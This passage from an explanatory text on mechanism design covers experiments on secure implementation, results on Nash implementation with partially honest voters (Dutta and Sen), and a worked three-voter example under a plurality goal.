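*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) reports the experiment mentioned in the section on multiple equilibria, in which participants chose their dominant strategies more often under a mechanism with a single Nash equilibrium than under one with many. The result supports the worry about bad equilibria, but the number of equilibria may not be the only cause. When misstating preferences usually does not lower participants' payoffs, they also have less chance to learn that honesty is in their interest. Saijo and colleagues regard secure mechanisms as a benchmark, because if people do not behave as predicted even under these, weaker forms of implementation are unlikely to work.

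### Voters who would rather be honest

Monotonicity is necessary because a voter's strategy remains a best response when the winner rises in her ranking, but the strategy may become weakly dominated. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava used this fact in 1991 to show that far more goals are attainable if voters never use such strategies. Those games still have equilibria that elect an unintended winner, and voters who adjust gradually can end up in them.

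A slight preference for honesty has a similar effect. In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen (2012) apply the truth bias from the section on stricter definitions to reports in a designed game. They prove that if there are three or more voters and at least one is truth-biased, every goal that meets the no-veto-power condition has a game that implements it, even if the goal is not monotonic. The designer does not need to know which voter is truth-biased.

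Under the plurality goal, a truth-biased voter can rule out an equilibrium that elects the wrong winner. Consider a version of Maskin's game in which the agreed alternative wins whenever all voters, or all but one, agree. Suppose all three voters submit *a* and report the rankings of voters 1, 2 and 3 as *acb*, *bca* and *cba*, but voter 3's true ranking is now *bca*. If no voter is truth-biased, this is an equilibrium, and it elects the wrong winner. If one of them is truth-biased, she corrects her list of rankings, because doing so does not change the result. At least one of the other two prefers *b* to *a* and can then gain by objecting too, which starts the contest, and *b* wins in equilibrium, as the goal requires. If voter 3's ranking really is *cba*, the list is true and the game elects *a*, the Condorcet loser, because the plurality goal prescribes that winner.
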